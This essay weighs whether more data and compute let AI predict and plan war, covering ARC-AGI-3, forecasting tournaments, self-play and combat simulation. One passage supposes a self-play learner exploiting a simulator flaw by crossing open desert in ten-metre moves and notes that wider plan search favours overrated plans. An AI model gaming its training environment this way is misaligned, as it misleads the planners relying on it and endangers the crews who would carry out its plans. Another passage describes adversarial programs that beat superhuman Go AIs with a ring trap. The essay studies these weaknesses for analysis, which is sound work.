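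War is harder to learn from than these games. ARC Prize itself says that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so the player needs to test it only once. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and finishing a level confirms that the player's theory was right. A battalion often can't tell from a successful river crossing whether its theory was right, and it can't start the crossing again if the theory was wrong. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the advance looks genuine, and calls the robustness of this ability the key question.

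### What raised the scores

Part of the jump from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent came from something other than larger models, more data or more compute. The evidence doesn't separate the effects of those three.

OpenAI showed this in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old open problem in mathematics but scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's private games. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the long record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The model produced a sixth as much output and used less compute, with no change in its size or training.

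On the private games, the setup's effect on GPT-6 Astra's results depended on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup: score | Standard setup: cost | Adapted setup: score | Adapted setup: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
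| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard setup, raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. The gain may not come simply from more inference-time compute, since the maximum run was also the cheapest on that setup, probably because a model that understands the game wastes fewer moves. Once the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, effort hardly mattered. A headquarters that wanted its software to learn during a campaign might therefore gain more from a good running record than from more processors.

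Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe similar software in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games, which are easier, two Claude models reached 99 per cent between them without changes to their weights. But such software may contain its designers' own knowledge of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation tested one example built by people who knew three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

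The models themselves did improve. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and, less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. No memory setting explains that difference. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. To isolate one cause, a developer would have to train pairs of models that differ only in size, or only in data, and test both on the same games.

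Practice on similar games may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of lookalike tasks and train on the solutions, so that a test meant to measure how models handle new problems measures practice instead. Its designers believe this happened, by intention or not, with the two earlier versions, which ask for the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the codes. The designers deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike its public ones, which makes such practice harder but doesn't rule it out.

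Scores on the older versions are a poor guide to scores on the new one, as we would expect if lookalike training had raised the older scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5 per cent on the first version and 81.7 on the second. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 96.5 and 83.9. On ARC-AGI-3, where the kind of puzzle is unfamiliar, Inkling scored 2.55 per cent and Sonnet 72.44. The list doesn't separate the two setups, so software may account for some of that difference.

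Older research had suggested a steadier relationship between accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers on pictures like their training data and on pictures from changed conditions, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Accuracy on the two was strongly correlated across different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. This favours scaling, because whatever improved a classifier on familiar pictures tended to improve it on unfamiliar ones too.

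But a classifier could follow this correlation and still do much worse in unfamiliar conditions. For example, its accuracy could rise from 80 to 90 per cent on familiar pictures and from 50 to 65 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The correlation was also weaker for some artificially altered pictures and for a set of tissue images. An army could use the correlation to predict performance in a new theatre only if it already had test pictures from there to measure it.

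### Mosul in 2014

In June 2014 the Islamic State took Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, who run a British decision-support consultancy, argue in the online journal of CEPA, a Washington think tank, that AI could not have prevented this. US Central Command had expected the Iraqi security forces to repel a few thousand fighters. But the Iraqi troop rolls included "ghost soldiers", men who collected half their salaries and never reported for duty. Solly and Tarshish conclude that even the most powerful algorithm produces poor results from poor data, and that trained people, unlike machines, adapt to new situations.

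The first conclusion is reasonable up to a point. A model given only the rolls would have overestimated the size of the garrison, no matter how many more rolls it had. This resembles the concept shift described above, because in most of the armies a model would have learned from, a name on the roll stands for a soldier in the barracks, and in Mosul it often didn't.

Mosul is no evidence for the second conclusion. Experienced officers misjudged the Iraqi forces and didn't adapt in time. If a machine would have made the same mistake from the same figures, it would have done no better or worse than they did.

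A machine with other records might have done better, because ghost soldiers don't eat, draw ammunition or appear in parade photographs. If a unit had 1,000 names on its roll and food for 600, software could have flagged the mismatch and checked every unit in the country each week, though a diligent clerk could have done the same. More compute would have made these checks easier, but only if someone had collected the food records and the officers who invented the soldiers had not falsified those records too. Even an accurate count would not have shown whether the men who were present would fight.

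No one has run the test that would settle this. It would give the files that Central Command had when Mosul fell in June 2014 to a model trained only on text from before that month, and to officers who didn't know the outcome. Today's models can't be tested fairly because their training text describes how Mosul fell.

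## Chance, missing information and how well humans predict

A model could learn everything there is to learn from past wars and still predict a battle wrongly, because a truck may stall, an order may get lost, or the enemy commander may not have decided what to do. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the word "friction" for the accidents, errors and delays that make simple things difficult. Human commanders face friction too, so it is a reason to doubt AI only if humans handle it better.

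### Friction and small causes

In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, Beyerchen (1992) argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear long before scientists studied nonlinearity systematically. In a linear system, small causes have small effects, and you can solve a problem by solving its parts and adding up the answers. Neither is reliably true in war. To explain what Clausewitz meant by chance, Beyerchen uses three sources of chance described by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Data and compute help with some of them much more than with others.

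Some chance averages out over many cases. If each of a battalion's sixty vehicles has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down on a night march, independently of the rest, the staff should expect about three breakdowns. On 97 nights out of 100, the battalion will have six or fewer. More records make the 5 per cent figure more accurate, and the staff can calculate these forecasts from it.

Chance can also come from a small cause with a large effect. One truck may stall in a single-lane ford and hold up everything behind it until daylight. If each vehicle has a 1 in 500 chance of stalling there, the chance that at least one does is about 11 per cent. A model with good records can calculate that risk, but it can't identify which truck will stall if the cause is a hairline crack in a fuel line that nobody has inspected. Beyerchen similarly uses the proverb in which an army loses for want of a horseshoe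 nail to argue that nobody can calculate in advance which nail will matter.

Poincaré's remaining source of chance is our habit of studying parts of the world separately. A battalion plans for its own sector, and then a neighbouring division retreats down the same road. The battalion sees this as bad luck, but an officer with reports from both sectors might have expected it. Data from other sectors does help with this kind of chance, and software could read reports from far more units than any one staff can.

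AI may reduce some of the friction in war. Beyerchen reads Clausewitz's "fog" as having more to do with distortion and overload than with a shortage of information. An army can buy the computing power needed to sort a large volume of reports.

### What a longer forecast costs

In the early 1960s the mathematician Edward Lorenz built a simple computer model of the weather from three linked equations. The equations contained no randomness, but a tiny change in the starting values could produce entirely different weather later. Processes like this, called chaotic, are hard to predict because nobody can measure the starting point exactly and the error keeps growing.

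Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every hour. If *e* is the error at the start and *T* is the largest error the user can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for this many hours:

$$t = \log_2(T/e)$$

Suppose a staff knows an enemy company's position to within 100 metres and can use a forecast of that position until the error reaches 800 metres. If the error doubles every hour, it grows to 200, 400 and then 800 metres, so the forecast is usable for three hours. The table shows how much longer it would be usable with better measurement.

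| Error at the start | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | 3.0 hours |
| 10 metres | 6.3 hours |
| 1 metre | 9.6 hours |
| 10 centimetres | 13.0 hours |

Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 3.3 hours, because an error that doubles every hour takes that long to grow tenfold. Another tenfold gain adds the same again. To forecast a whole day ahead, the staff would have to know the company's position to a twentieth of a millimetre, but the position of a hundred people spread through a wood can't be defined that precisely.

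Neither a faster computer nor training on more battles reduces the error at the start, though more battles may teach the model better rules for how companies move. But extra compute can help the staff estimate its own uncertainty better. Weather forecasters do this by running a model many times from slightly different starting points and counting the results. If 700 of 1,000 runs put the company east of the river, the staff can estimate the chance that it is there at 70 per cent, provided the model's rules are about right. That estimate may still be useful long after any single predicted position is too inaccurate to use.

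War most resembles a chaotic process when losses cause further losses. Clausewitz described how a beaten army loses heart, which leads it to lose more men and weapons, which lowers morale again. A small setback can become a rout this way. But no known equations govern a battle, and there is no reason to expect errors in predicting one to double at a steady rate. Beyerchen's evidence is a close reading of *On War*, so it shows how Clausewitz thought about war but not how sensitive real battles are to small causes.

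Much in war also keeps errors from growing. A radio call can correct a driver who takes a wrong turn, and a force five times as strong as its enemy can absorb many accidents. Beyerchen himself stresses that Clausewitz saw some simple proportional relationships in war. For instance, the less you demand of an opponent, the less you can expect him to resist. A staff may therefore be able to forecast next week's fuel needs but unable to predict how a firefight will stand in ten minutes.

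A force that reacts quickly can manage with shorter forecasts, since a commander needs to predict only as far ahead as it takes to act. In the example, a reserve that needs 6.3 hours to reach the enemy company requires a starting measurement accurate to 10 metres, while one that needs three hours can use the measurement the staff already has. Moving the reserve closer may be cheaper than buying better sensors. At the ford, keeping a recovery vehicle on the bank makes it much less important to know which truck will stall. Beyerchen similarly concludes that adaptability matters in doctrine as well as on the battlefield.

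AI can therefore help without making better predictions. If software cuts planning by three hours, the staff can use a forecast that looks three hours less far ahead. The forecast must still cover the troops' driving time, which more compute can't reduce.

### Strategic surprise

A spy or a satellite could find some missing facts, but others don't exist yet. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare asking where an enemy will move with asking what an opponent will play next in rock, paper, scissors. If an enemy commander hasn't decided whether to hold the far bank of a river, there is no decision for a sensor to detect. This uncertainty resembles the irreducible term in a scaling law, except that it may disappear once the commander decides.

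Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that AI cannot eliminate strategic surprise, partly because it lacks reliable data. Targets such as North Korea are hard to spy on, classification rules keep agencies from seeing each other's files, and adversaries use AI to produce false information in bulk. Developers can generate synthetic data, but it imitates the past. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

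His other cases concern people who had evidence or could have looked for it. Israel's head of military intelligence was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample signs that it would. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they found the idea too improbable. Brenner connects this with a paradox named after the scholar Michael Handel: a very risky attack seems unlikely, so the defender doesn't prepare for it, which makes the attack less risky.

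Brenner also argues that politics is harder to forecast than weather, because governments react to one another's moves, while the weather doesn't react to what people do about it. So warnings will always be probabilities, and some will be wrong.

Brenner's conclusion is almost certainly right but modest, because AI can be worth having without abolishing surprise. He accepts in the abstract of his longer journal article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), that AI will improve short-term political forecasting. Several of his cases even suggest a use for machines. Software is not swayed by career concerns and could run the Pearl Harbor game a thousand times overnight. A model that read the 1973 reports might have put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent when the intelligence chief put it near zero, though the chief could still have ignored that estimate.

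In the Cuban case, John McCone, the director of the CIA, lacked the same photographs as his analysts but still suspected missiles, because he thought the new Soviet air defences on the island must be there to protect something. The lack of data therefore didn't force anybody into the wrong answer. Whether an AI model would have reasoned like McCone or like his analysts depends on the model.

The rarity of surprise attacks is harder to overcome. Suppose a country suffers one surprise attack in twenty years and a system checks for signs of one every week. If the system raises a false alarm in one week out of twenty, it will produce about 52 false alarms for each attack. A government can't mobilise 52 times for nothing, so it will learn to discount the warnings. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, but there are very few real attacks to train it on.

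### Forecasting tournaments

Brenner writes that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". Forecasting tournaments test that claim by asking for the probability of single events and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. They also avoid the problem with testing today's models on past events such as the fall of Mosul, because nobody knows the outcome when a model answers.

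Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions, and found in 2005 that the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better, and AI developers now try to beat their results.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. If you give an event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, you score 0.3², or 0.09. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything earns 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, which also adjusts for how hard the questions were.

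In its first round, in 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat every model. The models then improved steadily, from 0.117 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Superforecasters still led by 0.017, about a year's progress for the models. Members of the public had ranked second, ahead of every model, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

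The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. The gains therefore come from search and software as well as from better models. Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind such specialised systems.

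One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and the newest systems answered different ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for measuring the systems against a snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also concedes that its adjustment for the different questions grows less reliable with time.

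The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by running a contest each season between a team of bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores, where zero would be a draw.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
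| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots fell further behind the professionals in early 2025 and then almost caught up. The professionals' lead last summer was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Adding more bots to a team didn't by itself improve its score. The ten best bots scored −0.3 as a team, and all 274 together scored −12.1.

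Some critics suspect that the models mostly copy the forecasts they are shown. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants normally see the platform's own probability. In *The Copier Line* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst called Dominus found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that probability, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. On ForecastBench's index, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the platform's probability and 51.5 without it. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that the information models add to the market price has not grown with scale.

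This is a reasonable caution against reading too much into the rankings, since an army has no market price for whether the enemy will attack on Friday. But the baseline models lack the tools that the best entrants use, and a human without access to news would also struggle. The superforecasters saw the market figures too. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating those figures, and Cassi's margin was slightly larger.

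The best human forecasters and the AI that matches them are also far from perfect. When Harford wrote, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the overall index, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving every event that later happened a 68.9 per cent chance, and every event that didn't a 31.1 per cent chance. That is much better than guessing, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is due to chance and how much a better forecaster could close.

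The tournaments cover some of what a commander needs. ForecastBench, for example, draws questions from a database of armed conflict. But its questions rest largely on public information, and few people have much reason to deceive the forecasters. A commander also has to predict what would happen if the battalion used the ford. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still rate the models below the top superforecasters. The institute's researchers are now using the strategy game Freeciv, where they can replay the same position with one decision changed, which is impossible with a real crossing.

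### Experts, formulas and feedback

People who doubt that AI can predict wars often leave out how badly humans predict them. Defenders of human commanders usually cite intuition, a trained ability to see at once what to do. Gerras and Hill (2025), two professors at the US Army War College, call the superiority of such intuition a dangerous assumption.

Expert intuition can be excellent. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and pilots, and found that they matched a situation to one they remembered, started with the first option that seemed to fit, and moved to another only if the first failed a closer look. Paul Meehl, another psychologist, compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas did as well or better. Daniel Kahneman explained the difference by arguing that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular,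 the expert has practised repeatedly, and feedback is prompt and clear.

War seldom meets those conditions. Most officers see little of it, the circumstances keep changing, and the results are slow and ambiguous. Many of the people who make the worst mistakes die before they can learn from them. Gerras and Hill conclude that the human advantage is a theory for researchers to test, but they don't claim to have shown that machines are already better.

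But Kahneman's conditions also apply to formulas. Meehl's formulas dealt with recurring cases, such as which prisoners would break parole, and drew on records of hundreds of similar people whose outcomes were known. A formula fitted to 95 wars doesn't have that advantage. It may give the same answer every time, which experts often don't, and still be wrong. Even if generals learn little from war, a machine may not learn more.

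Gerras and Hill reply that newer models can learn from a few examples and that a machine can survive its mistakes. A few examples are enough for many tasks, but they won't reveal a weak pattern among noisy outcomes. Surviving a mistake helps only if somebody can tell the machine what the mistake was, and that is often unclear after a battle. Gerras and Hill might have made more of a model's ability to learn from every battalion's crossings, since an officer mostly remembers his own.

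Formulas can also work with less data than Meehl's example implies. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who continued Meehl's work, found that a formula often predicted well even when it gave every relevant sign equal weight instead of fitting the weights to data. People still had to identify the relevant signs, which Dawes thought they were good at. This suggests having army officers choose which signs to watch for and software add them up.

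How far intuition can be trusted therefore depends on the decision. A drone crew in Ukraine that flies several missions a day works in something close to Klein's conditions until the enemy changes equipment, and so does a model trained on those missions. A government and its software have neither practice nor prompt feedback when the decision is whether to carry a war across a border.

Human and AI forecasters can fail together when the past is a bad guide. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. A single miss at 5 per cent proves little, but Alexander says that the best humans and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year.

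Tetlock's tournaments suggest one way to improve human forecasting. Superforecasters write down probabilities and are scored on them, which is feedback most generals never receive. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company and used to doubt machine forecasting, has come to think that judgement matters less than patient work with base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Armies could test how far that holds for them by having staff officers and models each give a probability, from the same reports, that the enemy will counterattack by morning, and repeating this several hundred times during exercises. The scores would show who predicts better at that level, but exercises could not provide enough cases to test predictions about whole wars.

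## Simulation, self-play and an opponent who adapts

An army with too few real battles to train an AI on can simulate more, even millions if it has enough computers. If the AI could learn as much from simulated battles as from real ones, the army could make up for missing records by buying more compute. How much the AI learns depends on whether the simulator's rules are right and whether the simulated enemy acts like the real one.

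### How self-play works

In self-play, a system generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself. In a board game, a neural network computes a probability for each legal move from the current position, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. At first these numbers are close to random. Two copies play a game to the end, picking moves according to the probabilities, and the rules determine who won. The training software then makes the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less, and moves the estimates closer to the actual result. The adjusted network then repeats the process over millions of games.

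A single win is little evidence that any one move was good, because the winner may have blundered and still won. Over many games, though, bad moves turn up more often in losses. A real battle happens only once, but a simulator can replay it until the effect of each decision is clear. In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay hard enough to learn from.

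Simple self-play can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock, paper, scissors, a network that favours rock trains its copy to favour paper, which trains the next one to favour scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how DeepNash, a 2022 program, dealt with this in Stratego, a board game in which both players hide the identity of their pieces. Its training method changes the learning rule so that play settles near an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. DeepNash ranked third among the expert players on an online Stratego site.

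### What compute buys when the rules are known

Andy Jones measured the return on compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Until play became perfect, ten times the training compute added about 500 rating points, enough to win roughly 95 games in 100 against the weaker version. A program given ten times the training compute could also play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. But each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that rate held, adding ten rows and ten columns would multiply it by about 280 million, even though the rules stayed the same.

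Better methods have since cut the cost of strong play. Stratego has an estimated 10⁵³⁵ possible states, and earlier projects spent millions of dollars on it without reaching the level of the best humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a "vastly superhuman" program that combines self-play with search during the game and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

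Generals.io, an online game, is closer to a military problem. Two players expand across a map they can only partly see, build up armies in real time and hunt for the enemy's general. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. It topped all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Their simulator runs more than 40 million frames a second on one processor, or about 3.5 trillion a day, whereas Min's dataset contains 1,708 real battles.

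So hidden information, bluffing and long-term planning don't by themselves put a problem beyond machines. This weakens Hunter and Bowen's general case, because all three were once reasons to think AI would struggle with war games. But the programs had the exact rules of their games. The designers of Generals.io specified everything that can happen in it, and nobody has done that for war.

### An attacker who notices

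Suppose an attacker can come from the north or the south, and has come from the north in 70 per cent of past attacks. The defender can guard only one side, and stops the attack if it comes from that side. A defender who learns the pattern perfectly and always guards the north stops 70 per cent of attacks until the attacker notices and switches to the south, and then stops none. A defender who picks a side at random each time, with equal odds, stops 50 per cent whatever the attacker does.

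Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to the opponent best able to take advantage of it. The table gives it in percentage points below the 50 per cent that the defender can guarantee.

| How often the defender guards the north | Attacks stopped, old pattern | Attacks stopped, best response by the attacker | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 70% | 0% | 50 points |
| 75% of the time | 60% | 25% | 25 points |
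| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Once the attacker switches, more old records don't help and can do harm. Say the defender has 1,000 records, 700 of them of northern attacks, and guards whichever side has the higher count. If the attacker now always goes south, 400 attacks will get through before the counts are even. With 10,000 records in the same proportion, 4,000 would. A defender who looked only at the last ten attacks would move south after at most six southern attacks, but an attacker who worked out that habit could exploit it too.

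Computing the equilibrium does help, and it needs no records of past attacks at all. It needs to know what each outcome is worth. Suppose a breakthrough in the north does three times as much damage as one in the south. If the defender guards the north with probability *q*, an attack there gets through with probability 1 − *q*, and an attack in the south with probability *q*. The defender should choose *q* so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring either side:

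$$3(1-q) = q$$

This gives *q* = 0.75 and an average loss of 0.75 units per attack. Guarding the two sides equally would lead the attacker to go north every time, raising the average loss to 1.5 units. One line of algebra solves a problem this small. In a game the size of Stratego, nobody can solve the equations directly, so programs use large amounts of compute to approach the answer through self-play and search.

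The equilibrium depends on accurate estimates of the damage. If an attack would in fact do equal damage in the north and the south, a defender who guards the north 75 per cent of the time lets an attacker who chooses the south through 75 per cent of the time, when an even split would have held that to 50. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't see where the guard is before choosing, which is hard to ensure with many drones overhead. And it applies only when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which isn't true of two states that both want to avoid a ruinous war.

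Human commanders also face enemies who adapt, and they may handle the problem worse than a program. People are bad at choosing at random, which a program does easily, and a general who lost after deciding by coin toss would have to justify that to an inquiry. But an officer may notice on the second southern attack that something has changed, and ask why, long before a count of past attacks would show it.

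### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

Programs that learned Go by self-play have been far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat one such program, KataGo. The opponent played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to the copy's network, until it found a weakness. The final version won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

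Amateurs could beat the adversary at ordinary Go. It beat KataGo by luring the program into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. KataGo lost less often when given far more time to search, but it still lost most games. The trick also worked on other Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The notes to *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* cite a news report of the match, published a few months before the article was accepted.

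Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns to train against each other. In the third, they built a new Go program on a different kind of network. All three could resist some known attacks, but freshly trained attackers still beat the first in 91 per cent of games, the second in 81 per cent and the third in 78 per cent, mostly with new versions of the same encirclement.

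Ordinary self-play had trained KataGo on an enormous number of games between good players, but on very few in which a bad player sets one particular trap. More games between good players don't fill that gap. Training against the trap helps, but each repair covered only the versions its makers had seen. This result weakens the hope that scale alone will make a military system robust, because war lacks Go's perfect information, fixed rules and automatic check on who won.

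To find a trick that beats a military AI, an enemy would need to practise against it or a similar system. The Go attackers had a copy of the program, or at least unlimited games against it, and an army would try hard to prevent such access. But an enemy may steal the model, or the two armies may use similar commercial models, so that a trick found on one works on the other. A general also has exploitable habits, but an enemy cannot look for them by playing a million games against a copy of the general.

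A test with a passive opponent can't reveal weaknesses of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching.

### A real battle in a simulator

Combat simulators rely on estimates of how far a gunner can see in dust, how often a shell penetrates, and when a frightened crew stops fighting. Hunter and Bowen discuss a battle that gave researchers an unusual chance to compare a simulator's results with what happened.

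On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm in the Iraqi desert, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans had 65 tanks and fighting vehicles against the Iraqis' 91, but won with hardly any losses. A team then surveyed the ground, interviewed soldiers and rebuilt the battle in SimNet, a network of linked simulators. Hunter and Bowen cite a Pentagon-sponsored volume on the project, *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992).

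Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, fed the same data into Janus, a simulator in which the computer calculates which vehicles see, hit and destroy which. They expected to have to adjust the simulator, because they thought the Iraqis' numbers would lead to more American losses. To their surprise, vehicle losses came out close to the real ones without adjustment. However, the simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds on average, compared with 125 in the battle.

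The battle is one of the best documented in history, but the modellers still had to fill gaps with assumptions. They treated every Iraqi vehicle as crewed and able to fight, although some had been empty or already destroyed. They left out Iraqi counterattacks because they had no reliable data on them. They included 147 Iraqi foot soldiers, while another team's simulation of the same battle included 310. They lacked figures for the Americans' depleted-uranium shells, so they gave the tanks weaker ones, which partly explains the extra shooting. Some of these choices favoured the Iraqis and others the Americans, and the resulting errors can cancel out. A correct total for one battle is therefore weak evidence that the same rules would give a correct total for the next.

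Christenson and Zirkle also simulated the battle in clear weather, and the two sides lost about equal numbers of vehicles. In bad weather, but with the Iraqis given the same heat-sensing sights as the Americans, the Iraqis came out ahead by nearly two to one. When the Iraqi vehicles also faced the attack, they destroyed about 65 of 67 American vehicles. Christenson and Zirkle warn that the clear-weather result can't be applied to the actual battle, because American commanders would have called in aircraft and changed their tactics.

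These runs help show which facts mattered, and how much an army must know about an enemy before it can trust a simulated battle. The Americans could inspect the Iraqi sights after the war. A planner who had guessed wrongly about them beforehand could have got almost any result, from a crushing American victory to a crushing Iraqi one, and a faster computer would not have corrected the error.

Imperfect simulations can still teach people to fight. Christenson and Zirkle attribute the American soldiers' confidence partly to simulated combat at places such as the army's National Training Center. But a soldier goes through a few dozen exercises and brings common sense to each, while a learning program goes through millions with only the score to guide it.

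### How a learner exploits a simulator's errors

Janus treated any vehicle that stood still for more than 30 seconds as partly under cover, with about 30 per cent of it exposed, even on open desert. If the vehicle then moved only ten metres, the smallest possible move, it kept that cover the whole way. Christenson and Zirkle plotted their vehicles' movements from the historical record, and when they tested the battle with vehicles exposed, the result hardly changed. A program trained by self-play would have no such record to follow. It might well learn to cross the desert in ten-metre moves, a tactic that would raise its win rate in the simulation but get a real tank crew killed.

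Searching through more plans makes this kind of problem worse, even when the simulator has no dramatic flaw. Suppose a staff compares plans that would each succeed half the time in reality. The simulator's estimate of each plan's chance of success is off by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking of 10 plans will then appear to succeed about 58 per cent of the time, the best-looking of 1,000 about 66 per cent, and the best-looking of a million about 74 per cent. The extra compute has only found plans that the simulator overrates more. Running each plan more times doesn't help, because the errors come from the simulator's rules and are the same in every run.

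Searching helps if some plans really are better than others. Suppose their true chances of success also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking of 1,000 plans will appear to succeed about 73 per cent of the time but will really succeed about 61 per cent of the time. That is well above the average plan, but half of the apparent gain is false. That share grows with the size of the simulator's errors, and a few large errors, such as treating open ground as cover, do more damage than many small ones.

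Engineers can reduce the problem by training a program in thousands of versions of the simulator, with different visibility, weapons and enemy equipment, so that it learns tactics that work in most of them. This takes a lot of compute but is worthwhile. It removes tricks that depend on one doubtful number, but not errors that all the versions share, such as the rule about stationary vehicles. To catch those errors, somebody has to try the plan with real vehicles, or at least read it and recognize that it is absurd. The Pentagon's Ender's Foundry, which draws on data from live exercises, could in principle catch some of them.

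In *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review by a NATO research group, Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026) note that exact methods for planning a sequence of decisions often fail in practice, partly because they require a model of the problem. The review covers 20 peer-reviewed uses of reinforcement learning to advise decision-makers in eight member countries. Most defence research on reinforcement learning has gone into autonomous machines, communication networks and training simulators, and relatively little into helping commanders make decisions.

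### Simulated people and generated data

A simulator has to model the enemy as well. In self-play, the enemy is a copy of the learner, with the same aims and the same willingness to take losses. A real enemy may care more about embarrassing a government than holding a river bank. One remedy is to have language models play the enemy, the allies and the civilians, since they are trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave.

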